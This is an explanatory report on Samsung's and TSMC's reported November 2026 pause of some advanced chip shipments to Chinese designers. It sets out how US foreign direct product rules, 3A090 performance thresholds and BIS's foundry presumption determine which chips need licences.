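# Samsung's November 2026 halt of some chip shipments to China, and the manufacturing options left to Chinese designers

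## How contract chipmaking works and why US law reaches it

On 19 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Samsung Electronics of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had suspended some chip shipments to Chinese customers. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect the same day had closed a route by which some Chinese companies got advanced chips made abroad without individual export licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The US rule could stop these shipments even though neither the manufacturers nor the customers were American.

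Samsung and TSMC are foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by others. Many of the best-known chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD, design processors but own no chip factories, because an advanced one costs well over ten billion dollars. TSMC works only for outside customers, while Samsung also designs its own phone processors and is one of the world's largest makers of memory chips.

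TSMC is a far larger foundry than Samsung. Counterpoint Research (2026) put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 6.4% and China's SMIC third at 5%. For the second quarter, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gave TSMC 72.5% on revenue of nearly $40.2 billion, Samsung 5.9% on $3.26 billion and SMIC 5.4% on just over $3 billion. Counterpoint's estimate of Samsung's share that quarter was one percentage point higher, at 6.9%.

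These shares cover every kind of chip a foundry makes, so they understate Samsung's importance to a designer who wants the newest technology, which very few companies can supply. Samsung and Intel both had chips of the latest, 2 nm generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC booked its first 2 nm revenue in the second quarter. Samsung's difficulty is yield, the fraction of chips on each wafer that work, and Counterpoint still regards yield as the key to winning more orders for advanced chips.

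### From design file to finished chip

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI processor, Samsung manufactures it in South Korea, a packaging company in Taiwan finishes it and a Chinese data centre buys it. The designer's engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software and send Samsung a design file. So far, only technical data has crossed a border. Samsung turns the file into masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of circuitry onto a silicon wafer. The wafers go through hundreds of processing steps over weeks or months. A finished wafer carries a few dozen large AI processors or several hundred phone chips, called dies, which are still joined together.

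Samsung holds the chips at this point and is the exporter when it sends the wafers to Taiwan. The packaging company, which US rules call an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company, cuts the wafers apart, tests the dies and mounts the good ones in housings with electrical contacts. It then ships the finished processors to China and is the exporter for that shipment. The designer takes delivery and sells the processors to the data centre. US rules treat this sale within one country as an "in-country transfer". If Samsung had done the packaging in Korea, there would have been only one export, directly from Samsung to China.

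The duty to get a licence falls on whoever exports or transfers the chip. The designer knows most about what the chip can do, but is usually the recipient when it is shipped to China. A foundry cannot avoid the restrictions by handing its wafers to a packager. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), or BIS, the Commerce Department office that writes export rules and grants licences, restated that packaging companies face the same presumption about advanced chips when they export them. Since the duty applies to the shipment, a foundry can be left with finished wafers that it has no permission to send anywhere.

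### What a process name means

Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing technology, called a process, in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), such as 28 nm, 16 nm or 7 nm. The number once corresponded roughly to the size of a feature on the transistor, the tiny switch from which all logic circuits are built, but nothing in a 7 nm chip now has to measure seven nanometres. A 7 nm process fits more transistors into a given area than a 28 nm one, but well short of the sixteen times as many (four times in each direction) that the names would imply if they were literal. A smaller number still means a newer and denser process from the same foundry, but the names are only a rough guide when comparing foundries.

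Besides greater density, a newer process offers lower energy use. Each time a circuit switches on, it draws energy roughly equal to C × V², where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors with shorter wires have less capacitance, and better transistors can work at a lower voltage. If a hypothetical new process cuts capacitance by 30% and voltage by 10%, energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.9², or about 57% of what it was, so the same electricity supports about 1.75 times as much computing. A designer who moves through several generations gets a gain of this kind at each one. Data centres have limited power and cooling, so computing per watt largely determines how much AI work a building can do.

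The step to 16 nm (some foundries call their equivalent 14 nm) also changed the transistor's shape. In older, flat transistors, the gate, which turns the current on and off, sits on top of the channel the current flows through. As the channel shrank, more current leaked through when the transistor was meant to be off. Foundries responded by standing the channel up as a thin fin and wrapping the gate around three sides of it. US rules classify logic chips as advanced from this generation onward. Most leading AI chips are made at 7 nm or smaller, according to The Straits Times.

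### What memory and packaging add

A fast processor is of little use if memory can't supply data quickly enough. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, and the processor must read nearly all of them to produce each fragment of a word. If those numbers fill 70 gigabytes, memory that delivers 700 gigabytes a second allows at most ten full readings a second, however fast the processor is. Memory that delivers 3,500 gigabytes a second allows at most fifty.

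Chipmakers raise that ceiling with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack eight or more memory chips, run thousands of vertical connections through the stack and place it right beside the processor. Nvidia adapted its H20 chip from the H100 for China, to fit under US limits. The H20 has fewer computing cores than the H100 but kept its HBM, which made it well suited to running finished AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

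An ordinary circuit board cannot carry that many connections between memory and processor. In advanced packaging, the packager mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, so that they work almost as one chip. The same technique can join several processor dies. The Congressional Research Service observed that a company might group older-process chips this way to make up for the lack of one advanced chip. Controls on processes alone would therefore leave a gap, and US controls also cover HBM and some packaging tools.

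### Why a factory in Korea or Taiwan must obey BIS

US export rules apply to goods, wherever they are, and to the people who ship them. Goods made abroad can come under these rules through the foreign direct product rule, which is a family of rules. The one that matters most here deals with advanced computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) gives the wording. For the rule to cover a chip, the chip has to meet conditions about how it was made, what it is and where it is going.

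The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "direct product" as whatever results immediately from using a technology or piece of software. A chip qualifies under these rules if it is itself the direct product of certain controlled technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where any "major component" is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A machine built in the Netherlands or Japan counts if listed US technology directly produced it, and one such machine on the line is enough. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reported that US controls cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan because their equipment contains US technology.

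The advanced computing rule covers only listed items, chiefly the control-list entry 3A090 for powerful AI and data-centre chips, along with computers and components that contain them. A washing-machine controller from the same factory is not covered, although separate rules for certain blacklisted companies cover foreign-made items of any kind. The presumption places an advanced-process logic chip in 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, unless shown otherwise through a permitted route.

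The last condition is the destination. Under the 2024 text, the exporter had to know that the chip was going to a listed country, or to a company anywhere in the world that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The text also covered technology that such a company had developed for making a mask, wafer or die, a description that fits a Chinese designer's file well. "Knowledge" in these rules includes being aware of a high probability, so a foundry can't avoid the condition just by not asking. BIS has since extended the destination condition to the whole world, and the November 2026 rule kept it that way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

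A chip that meets all these conditions is "subject to" US export rules, but it does not necessarily need a licence. The exporter has to determine whether this class of chip, going to this customer for this use, requires one, and whether an exception applies. There is little doubt that the Shanghai company's AI processor needs a licence, because Samsung's Korean lines use American equipment, the chip is on the list and the customer is Chinese.

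BIS can fine a foundry that ships anyway up to twice the value of the transactions. The South China Morning Post reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over chips it had made to a design ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei, the Chinese technology company that the United States has barred from receiving goods made with US technology. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced a maximum penalty of $252 million on Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegal shipments worth about $126 million. BIS has also penalized a foreign company, the German firm Robert Bosch, which agreed to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million of foreign-made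 sensors and similar parts to Huawei (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026).

A billion dollars is about 2.5% of TSMC's quarterly revenue, but nearly a third of the quarterly revenue of Samsung's foundry business. If fines were the only penalty, a large foundry might treat them as a cost of doing business. A denial order is a more serious threat because it cuts a company off from trade in goods under US export rules. Applied Materials' settlement included a suspended denial order, and Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* described such an order as "effectively the death penalty" for a company as dependent on exports as Applied Materials. A foundry under a denial order would lose access to new machines, spare parts and software, and an advanced line would not run for long without them.

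Samsung has a further reason to be careful because its factories in China now depend on BIS's permission for certain controlled equipment. They could previously receive such goods without individual licences under a programme, but in September 2025 BIS decided to remove them from it, with effect from the end of that year.

### The controls since October 2022

BIS had already used a foreign direct product rule in 2020 to stop foundries making chips for Huawei. On 7 October 2022 it imposed controls on China as a whole, covering advanced computing chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, which it summarised a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with modified chips for China, and in October 2023 BIS brought those under the controls by adding total processing performance (operations per second combined with the bit length of the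 numbers) and performance density (that figure relative to the chip's area) to its measures of a chip. In December 2024 it added controls on HBM and more chipmaking equipment, along with new foreign direct product rules. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce, and the foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which created the presumption and the routes for overcoming it. Policy on finished American chips then loosened. BIS approved sales of the H20 to China in August 2025, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounted. The following month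 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review, on certain conditions. Policy on chips that Chinese companies design themselves tightened instead. The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), reduced the routes around the presumption, which BIS said was meant to give it oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

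## What Samsung and TSMC reportedly stopped

Neither company has announced a halt. The information comes from anonymous sources, and nearly everything known about Samsung comes from one Financial Times report of 19 November. *엔비디아도 부족한데 삼성·TSMC까지?* (김, 2026), published the next day by the Korean outlet Newsway, recounts that the newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter. Those people said Samsung and TSMC had recently told Chinese customers that they would hold back certain processors while they applied to the US Commerce Department for export licences.

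Outlets in Korea, Hong Kong and Russia repeated the story within a day or two, but they were all passing on the same article, so their reports don't confirm it independently. Reuters did its own reporting on TSMC, which The Straits Times carried on 20 November, but credited the Financial Times for the news of Samsung's halt. Nikkei Asia also had its own information about TSMC. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), published on 22 November, was still about TSMC and included a warning about phone, television and car chips. By early December, there seems to have been no fuller account of Samsung's side and no report that either company had resumed shipping.

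There is still good reason to believe the Financial Times about Samsung. BIS published its rule on Monday 16 November and put it into force that Thursday, so any foundry with Chinese designs on its advanced lines had three days to decide what it could still ship. On 17 November, two days before the story broke, 이 (2026) reported in the Korean trade daily ETNews that the United States had sharply cut back a "fast track" through approved packaging companies, and that this was affecting Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The article shows that people who follow Samsung expected the rule to hurt it, though it is not evidence that Samsung stopped anything.

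### What is known about Samsung's halt

Samsung reportedly told Chinese customers that it was pausing shipments of some processors and would seek licences to ship them. The customers' contracts presumably still stand.

No report gives the products affected, the processes Samsung makes them on, the number of customers notified or the value of the goods. 박 (2026) noted in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, that the scale of the halt was unconfirmed. The sales at risk must be far below the total revenue of Samsung's foundry business, a little over $3 billion a quarter, because that total includes sales to customers such as Nvidia and chips made on older processes.

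It is also unclear whether Samsung has stopped making the chips or only stopped shipping them. The Financial Times' sources spoke of shipments. If Samsung is still processing wafers for its Chinese customers, finished chips are accumulating in Korea and could leave soon after a licence arrives. If it has stopped starting new wafers, customers will have to wait weeks or months after the licence for their chips to be made. Samsung may not want to leave the machines idle in the meantime, and might well give the capacity to another customer. Its advanced lines were already running at maximum levels early in the year, according to Beijing Bulletin's *Samsung foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins*, a June 2026 article based on reporting by The Korea Herald.

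It is also unclear whether Samsung's halt covers phone chips. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *英媒：台积电与三星公司因美国限制暂停部分对华供货* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times article by the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, says the halt extended to consumer electronics, including smartphone processors. But the only phone brands it names are Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, which it lists as buyers of chips from TSMC. Nobody has reported that Samsung is holding back a phone processor for a Chinese customer.

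Samsung has added no details of its own, as far as the coverage shows. Faisal (2026) wrote in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* on 21 November that neither company had publicly confirmed which product lines were frozen. In November 2024, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that Samsung had notified customers of an earlier US-ordered stop, and Samsung declined to comment then too, according to Wccftech. The 2024 stop concerned chips at 7 nm and below, whereas the presumption in the current rules begins at the 16/14 nm generation. An article that connects Samsung's China shipments with a 7 nm limit is therefore probably about the earlier stop.

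### Did Samsung cut off Baidu's Kunlun unit and ByteDance?

Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the Chinese search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, come up repeatedly in coverage of Samsung's reported halt. Published accounts differ on how they are involved.

According to iNews24, the Financial Times named Kunlun and ByteDance as Samsung customers. The Sputnik summary likewise lists a Baidu unit and ByteDance among Samsung's Chinese customers but gives no further detail. Being customers does not mean that their shipments were among those Samsung stopped.

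Faisal, however, wrote in Paktechstan, a small technology site, that Samsung had halted shipments to both. The article cites Seoul Economic Daily, a Korean business newspaper, but does not say how the newspaper knew. Seoul Economic Daily may have had a source inside Samsung or one of the customers. It may also have misread the Financial Times' list of customers as a list of companies that Samsung had cut off, an easy mistake when a story passes through several languages in two days.

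The iNews24 article by 박 named the two companies, then cautioned that not all chip shipments to them had stopped. Taken literally, this implies that some had, but it could equally be the reporter's own interpretation of the word "some" in the original story.

The rules make a stop likely for any chip that Kunlun or ByteDance designed itself and had made on an advanced process. Both companies are Chinese, and Reuters reported that the US list of approved designers (those whose own statement about a chip's performance can overcome the presumption) contains no mainland Chinese firm. An AI processor from Kunlun is also the kind of product the controls are aimed at. If Samsung had finished chips of that kind waiting in Korea on 19 November, sending them would have been a serious legal risk, but nobody has established whether it had any. The safest reading is that Kunlun and ByteDance are Samsung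 customers whose advanced chips probably can't ship without a licence, and that a complete stop in deliveries to them is unproven.

### TSMC's instructions

Much more is known about TSMC, because two people who had reviewed its guidance described it to Reuters. They said TSMC had given instructions to halt orders on processes of 16 nm and below that fall under the new rule, unless the customer obtains a US export licence. The instructions do not cover chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, AMD, Apple or the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, all of which are on the approved list.

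Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm processes for chips that do not use HBM or need advanced packaging. A 28 nm controller for a household appliance would qualify, but an AI processor that joined several 28 nm dies, the workaround that the Congressional Research Service described, would not.

The guidance also calls for TSMC's staff to look more closely at where a customer operates, who its parent company and major shareholders are, which packaging company will finish the chips and what route the goods will take. The checks extend to orders from overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia.

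The amount of advanced work TSMC was doing for Chinese designers before the rule is less certain. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to its 7 nm process before 19 November, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements behind those chips. If the source is right, those designers lost a valuable option, since the 28 nm process that TSMC still offers is a poor substitute for making AI processors.

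People briefed on the matter told Nikkei Asia, in reporting relayed by Faisal, that the affected customers also included Xiaomi, which is developing its own phone processors, and many Chinese designers of car chips. Before the rule, a foundry could avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip was not for AI, with phone chips the clearest example, but that exemption has now narrowed. A person in the industry told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the wait could still disrupt production considerably.

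Most Oppo and Vivo phones use processors designed by MediaTek or the American company Qualcomm. The rule depends on who designed the chip, and MediaTek is an approved designer, so a Vivo phone with a MediaTek processor isn't in the same position as a Xiaomi phone with a processor that Xiaomi designed. The Financial Times named Oppo and Vivo alongside Xiaomi as phone brands for which TSMC makes processors, but that doesn't establish that Oppo's and Vivo's supplies have stopped.

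Nikkei reported that TSMC had put shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese chip developers on hold while it reviewed compliance. The non-Chinese developers may have been included because the rule also covers designers in some other countries, among them Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam. Ownership is another possible reason, since a European start-up with a large Chinese shareholder would attract attention under TSMC's new checks. TSMC can release a shipment held for a compliance review as soon as it is satisfied that the chip needs no licence, which could take days, whereas a shipment waiting for a licence depends on the US government. Some of the customers on hold in November may therefore have had their chips released since, without needing a licence and without anyone reporting it.

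In its only on-the-record statement, TSMC told Reuters by e-mail on 20 November that it was aware of the new regulations and would comply with them "as applicable", and that it did not comment on market rumours. The statement is consistent with everything Reuters reported but does not confirm any of it.

### How far TSMC's practice is a guide to Samsung's

The reports about Samsung differ a good deal from those about TSMC, so details from TSMC can't reliably fill the gaps in the Samsung story. Some coverage nonetheless treats the two companies as one.

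| | Samsung | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original reporting | Financial Times, perhaps Seoul Economic Daily | Financial Times, Reuters, Nikkei Asia |
| Company statement | None on the halt | Will comply with the rules; no comment on rumours |
| What stopped | Shipments of certain processors | Shipments of certain processors; affected orders at 16 nm and below |
| Who seeks the licence | Samsung | TSMC, according to the Financial Times; the customer, according to Reuters |
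| Older processes | No report | 28 nm and 40 nm generally available, without HBM or advanced packaging |
| New checks on customers | No report | Locations, owners, packaging companies, shipping routes, intermediaries |
| Chinese companies linked to the halt | Kunlun and ByteDance, on conflicting accounts | Xiaomi and many car-chip designers |
| Non-Chinese customers | No report | Several on hold |

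Of the restrictions reported at TSMC, the process limit is the safest to assume for Samsung too, because it comes from the US rule, which sets the same limit for every foundry it covers, including Samsung's Korean lines. A Chinese designer with an order on Samsung's 14 nm process or anything newer should therefore assume the order needs a licence until Samsung says otherwise.

It is unclear whether Samsung's halt affects car chips. Nio, a Chinese electric carmaker, uses Samsung's 5 nm process for its autonomous driving chips, as Beijing Bulletin reported in June, and the larger carmaker BYD was in talks with Samsung about 4 nm and 2 nm orders. Nikkei's sources said that TSMC's hold had affected many Chinese car-chip designers, which suggests that Samsung's halt should have stopped Nio's chips too. But none of the reports on the halt mentions Nio or BYD, and Nio could have chips in stock,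 or shipments that left Korea before the rule took effect and can still arrive under the transitional terms.

TSMC's conditions for older processes are harder to apply to Samsung. The presumption does not cover a 28 nm chip at either company, so the ban on HBM and advanced packaging looks like TSMC's own precaution. Samsung might adopt a similar ban or judge each design separately. The choice matters more at Samsung than at most foundries, because Samsung makes logic chips and memory, does its own packaging, and sells custom AI chips by offering all three together. A Chinese customer who wanted that combination on an older process would be asking for the HBM and advanced packaging that TSMC now refuses.

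Samsung must know enough about its customers to tell whose chips need a licence, so its screening presumably covers parent companies and destinations. Samsung decides for itself whether to check minority shareholders too, or orders from a customer's subsidiary in Japan. TSMC has a particular reason to be strict because of its troubles over Sophgo, and Samsung might or might not accept a designer that TSMC has turned away.

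The accounts also conflict on who has to apply for export licences. *台積電和三星據報暫停出口部分晶片至中國* (2026), from now財經 in Hong Kong, relays the Financial Times' report that the foundries would stop shipping and apply to the Commerce Department themselves. Reuters' sources said TSMC's orders were frozen unless customers obtained the licences. Both accounts may be true of different orders, or one set of sources may have been imprecise. Samsung's customers would benefit from settling this early, because otherwise they and Samsung could each wait for the other to apply.

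### Samsung's memory chips and its plants in China

The reports concern processors that Samsung makes to other companies' designs. Samsung's much larger business in China is memory, which it designs itself and sells as a standard product. Nothing in the coverage suggests that memory sales have stopped, and the presumption applies to logic chips. This is another reason to be wary of the claim that Samsung halted shipments to ByteDance, since a complete halt would also have cut off memory for ByteDance's large data centres.

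Chinese technology companies' problem with memory is its price. now財經 noted that memory prices had reached record highs before the halt and that Chinese foundries such as SMIC were short of capacity, so the companies were already struggling to find parts when the processors stopped coming. HBM was already under US controls. Each stack of Samsung's newest generation, HBM4, sits on a base die that Samsung makes on its own 4 nm process, but that doesn't make HBM part of the reported halt, since the design is Samsung's and the older restriction already applied to Chinese customers.

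Samsung's factories inside China raise a separate licensing question because they need a steady supply of imports, from spare parts to chemicals (Fortune, 2025). Until the end of 2025, they had waivers with no end date, provided Samsung met security requirements and disclosed certain information to the US government. Washington replaced the waivers with annual approvals. It granted Samsung one for chipmaking equipment for 2026, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *US approves Samsung chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026, source says*, a December 2025 Reuters story in The Korea Times.

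That licence covers only the machines Samsung brings into its own plants. Any licence to send a Chinese designer's processors from Korea to China would be separate. The two could easily be confused around the turn of the year, when the 2026 equipment approval expires and Samsung needs a new one. News reports at that time of a US licence for Samsung in China may be about the equipment, not the chips it stopped shipping in November.

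## How to tell whether a Chinese-designed chip needs a US licence

A foundry outside China now needs a US licence to send a Chinese company practically any logic chip that the company designed and ordered on a 16/14 nm or newer process, whether the chip is for training AI models or for a television. Until 19 November 2026, the need for a licence depended mostly on how many transistors the chip had and who packaged it. It can still depend on those factors for designers in Europe, Japan or Korea.

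A foundry can work through the decision in this order:

1. Is it a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or newer process, or one with non-planar transistors such as fins? If not, the presumption does not apply, and the foundry only has to compare the chip's real performance with the control list.
2. Where is the designer, and where does its ultimate parent have its headquarters?
3. Is the designer approved or authorised? If so, its own statement of the chip's performance can overcome the presumption. No company with a Chinese parent can be either.
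4. If the designer is neither, can the foundry or an approved packaging company vouch for the transistor count? Since 19 November this has been no help to a designer with a Chinese location or parent.
5. Who will receive the chip? The earlier answers settle only how the foundry must classify it. A chip in 3A090.a needs a licence if it is going to a company with its headquarters in China, wherever that company takes delivery.

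The number in a process's name does not always show whether a chip counts as advanced. BIS defines the 16/14 nm generation by a chart in the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap, and it treats every logic chip with non-planar transistors as advanced. Intel's old 22 nm process used non-planar transistors with fins, so a chip made on it counts as advanced despite the larger number.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. Distributors that resell finished processors and phone makers that export phones classify their goods by what the goods can actually do.

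### Why the presumption exists

In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a list of warning signs that a customer had described an AI chip as something else. The most concrete was a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A foundry that received such a design had to investigate, and to consult BIS if it could not resolve its doubts. For a smaller chip, it had little evidence except the customer's description.

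A year later TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made, despite the 2020 ban on supplying Huawei. The die matched the Sophgo design, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nm and below to Chinese customers. BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Samsung reportedly sent its own customers a notice that month, which suggests it was under a similar order.

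Letters to individual foundries are a stopgap, and two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) published a rule for all foundries and explained why the warning signs had not been enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A foundry's contract might forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and even with the file, it is hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be. If another company did the packaging, the foundry might never learn what its dies were used in. BIS also described persistent attempts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

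BIS therefore based the new test on facts that a customer cannot easily misstate. A foundry knows which process it used and can establish the transistor count with the packager. BIS treated every chip made on an advanced process as a suspected AI chip until someone it trusted vouched for it. Foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025. That month BIS also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, its blacklist of companies whose purchases of goods covered by US export rules need a licence.

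### What puts a chip in 3A090.a

A data-centre chip belongs in 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It also belongs there if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is at least 5.92. The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers and add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this rate by 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the speed on a datasheet normally includes the doubling already. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Manufacturers often quote a second, higher speed for data that contains many zeros, which BIS ignores.

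Baidu's first Kunlun processor is a good example because Samsung manufactured it, on a 14 nm process and with HBM. The companies gave its speed as 260 trillion operations a second, which it reaches with 8-bit numbers. That is 130 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 130 × 8, or 2,080. At 16 bits the chip performs about 64 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,024. The foundry would use the higher figure, 2,080.

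Kunlun's TPP of 2,080 is well under 4,800 but above 1,600, so its performance density matters. This is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies with non-planar transistors. Kunlun would reach the 3A090.a threshold of 5.92 if its die were no larger than about 351 mm². With a larger die it would fall outside 3A090.a but probably still be controlled. The next entry, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-centre chips, including those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density between 3.2 and 5.92. Kunlun would fall in that range with a die between about 351 and 650 mm². Chips in 3A090.b also need a licence for China.

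Nvidia's H20 falls just below one of these limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 falls into 3A090.b if its density is at least 1.6. The H20's density is about 2.9, so it would be covered if its TPP reached 2,400.

Neither entry covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker did not design or market for data centres, so phone, television and most car chips normally fall outside both. But under the presumption, the foundry must assume both that the chip is powerful enough for 3A090.a and that it is a data-centre product. The second assumption removes the exemption for consumer chips, so a phone processor with a fraction of Kunlun's computing power can need the same licence.

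### Who could vouch for a chip under the January 2025 rule

BIS accepted any one of three kinds of evidence: a statement from a trusted designer, a transistor count from the foundry, or a transistor count from a trusted packaging company.

An approved designer only needs to supply a datasheet showing that the chip's TPP and performance density keep it out of 3A090.a. The original list of approved designers had 33 names. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Tesla, but the list also includes MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony of Japan, and Infineon, NXP and Nokia from Europe. A listed company's own figures are accepted, but its chips can still fall under 3A090.a, as Nvidia's best AI processors do.

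To join the list, a company has to describe its ownership and any dealings with governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips it expects to design, and accept on-site reviews by US officials. A committee of US agencies decides on each application. A rejected applicant faces no new licence requirement and can apply again. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, cannot apply. BIS reasoned that such companies could be heavily pressured to give foundries false information. China is in D:5, so Xiaomi could not get onto the list regardless of its compliance record.

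BIS also accepts statements from "authorised" designers, mostly allied-country companies that it has not yet examined. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that cooperate closely with Washington on export controls, and must have no location or parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The foundry has to report the designer's products and quantities to BIS every quarter and complete a vetting form, which covers, for instance, whether the order is too large for the company's size, whether the company is paying more than the market price, and whether a freight company is listed as the final destination.

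This status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off for this status from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer is authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. BIS's summary suggests that the 180 days run from the deadline, but the rule's text counts them from the application. If they run from the application, a company that applied on 31 December would have until 29 June 2027, while one that applied before July 2026 would lose its status at the end of 2026.

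### The transistor limits

Designers without approved or authorised status had to rely on a transistor count. The foundry could supply it if it packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Otherwise, an approved packaging company had to supply it. The 24 approved companies include ASE, Amkor, Intel, TSMC and, as 이 pointed out, six Korean companies. Samsung is one of the six, so it could supply the count for any chip it packaged, whether the chip was made by its own foundry or another.

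The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The rule gives no figure for 2028. The limit stays at 30 billion for chips with HBM. The higher limits presumably allow for ordinary chips such as phone and laptop processors, which gain transistors every year.

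Only logic dies from advanced processes count towards the transistor total. If a package holds a 7 nm processor with 12 billion transistors, a second 7 nm die with 10 billion and a 28 nm die with 3 billion, the total is 22 billion.

A foundry can quickly estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the greatest density the process allows. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the estimate for a 250 mm² die is just under 23 billion, which is below the limit. This method overstates the true number, often by a lot, because no real design is packed that tightly throughout. If the estimate is above the limit, the foundry can count the transistors by running standard checking software on the design file.

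The transistor count was useful because anyone could check it, but it is a rough guide to what a chip can do. Nvidia's A100, the leading data-centre processor of 2020, has 54 billion transistors on an 826 mm² die, a TPP of 4,992 and a performance density of about 6. A chip half the size would pass the count with 27 billion transistors, but its TPP of roughly 2,500 at the same density would still put it in 3A090.a. The count hardly excludes anything made on a 14 nm process, which fits about 33 million transistors into a square millimetre. Even the largest die that standard equipment can print, at 858 mm², would hold only about 28 billion.

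A low count therefore overcame the presumption, but it did not change whether the chip was listed. BIS said it made the customer's own account of the chip more believable. If that account showed a TPP in the controlled range, the foundry still needed a licence. But a foundry with a low count also had much less reason to suspect a false account.

This may be how Chinese AI designers kept the access to TSMC's 7 nm process that a source described to Reuters in the report carried by The Straits Times. A chip with 30 billion transistors would take up about 330 mm² on that process, enough for a substantial AI processor. Ordering such a chip could have been lawful until 19 November if its real performance was below the limits and the 2024 letter to TSMC did not forbid it. The actual arrangements remain unverified and may have been quite different.

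The January 2025 rule applied to a great many chips, yet BIS expected it to produce only about 375 more licence applications a year. The agency evidently thought that a statement or a transistor count would be enough to clear nearly every order without a licence.

### What BIS changed in November 2026

BIS no longer accepts transistor counts from foundries or approved packagers to overcome the presumption for designers from certain countries. According to 이 in ETNews, who gave the most exact account, this applies if the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In these cases, only a statement from an approved or authorised designer can still overcome the presumption.

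In its official summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote more vaguely that it was reducing the number of pathways for designers in destinations that need a licence for advanced AI chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster listed those destinations as the same three country groups and five countries, and confirmed that the narrowed pathways depend on the location of the designer or of its ultimate parent's headquarters. The exact boundaries of the list hardly matter for Chinese companies, because China is in country group D:5.

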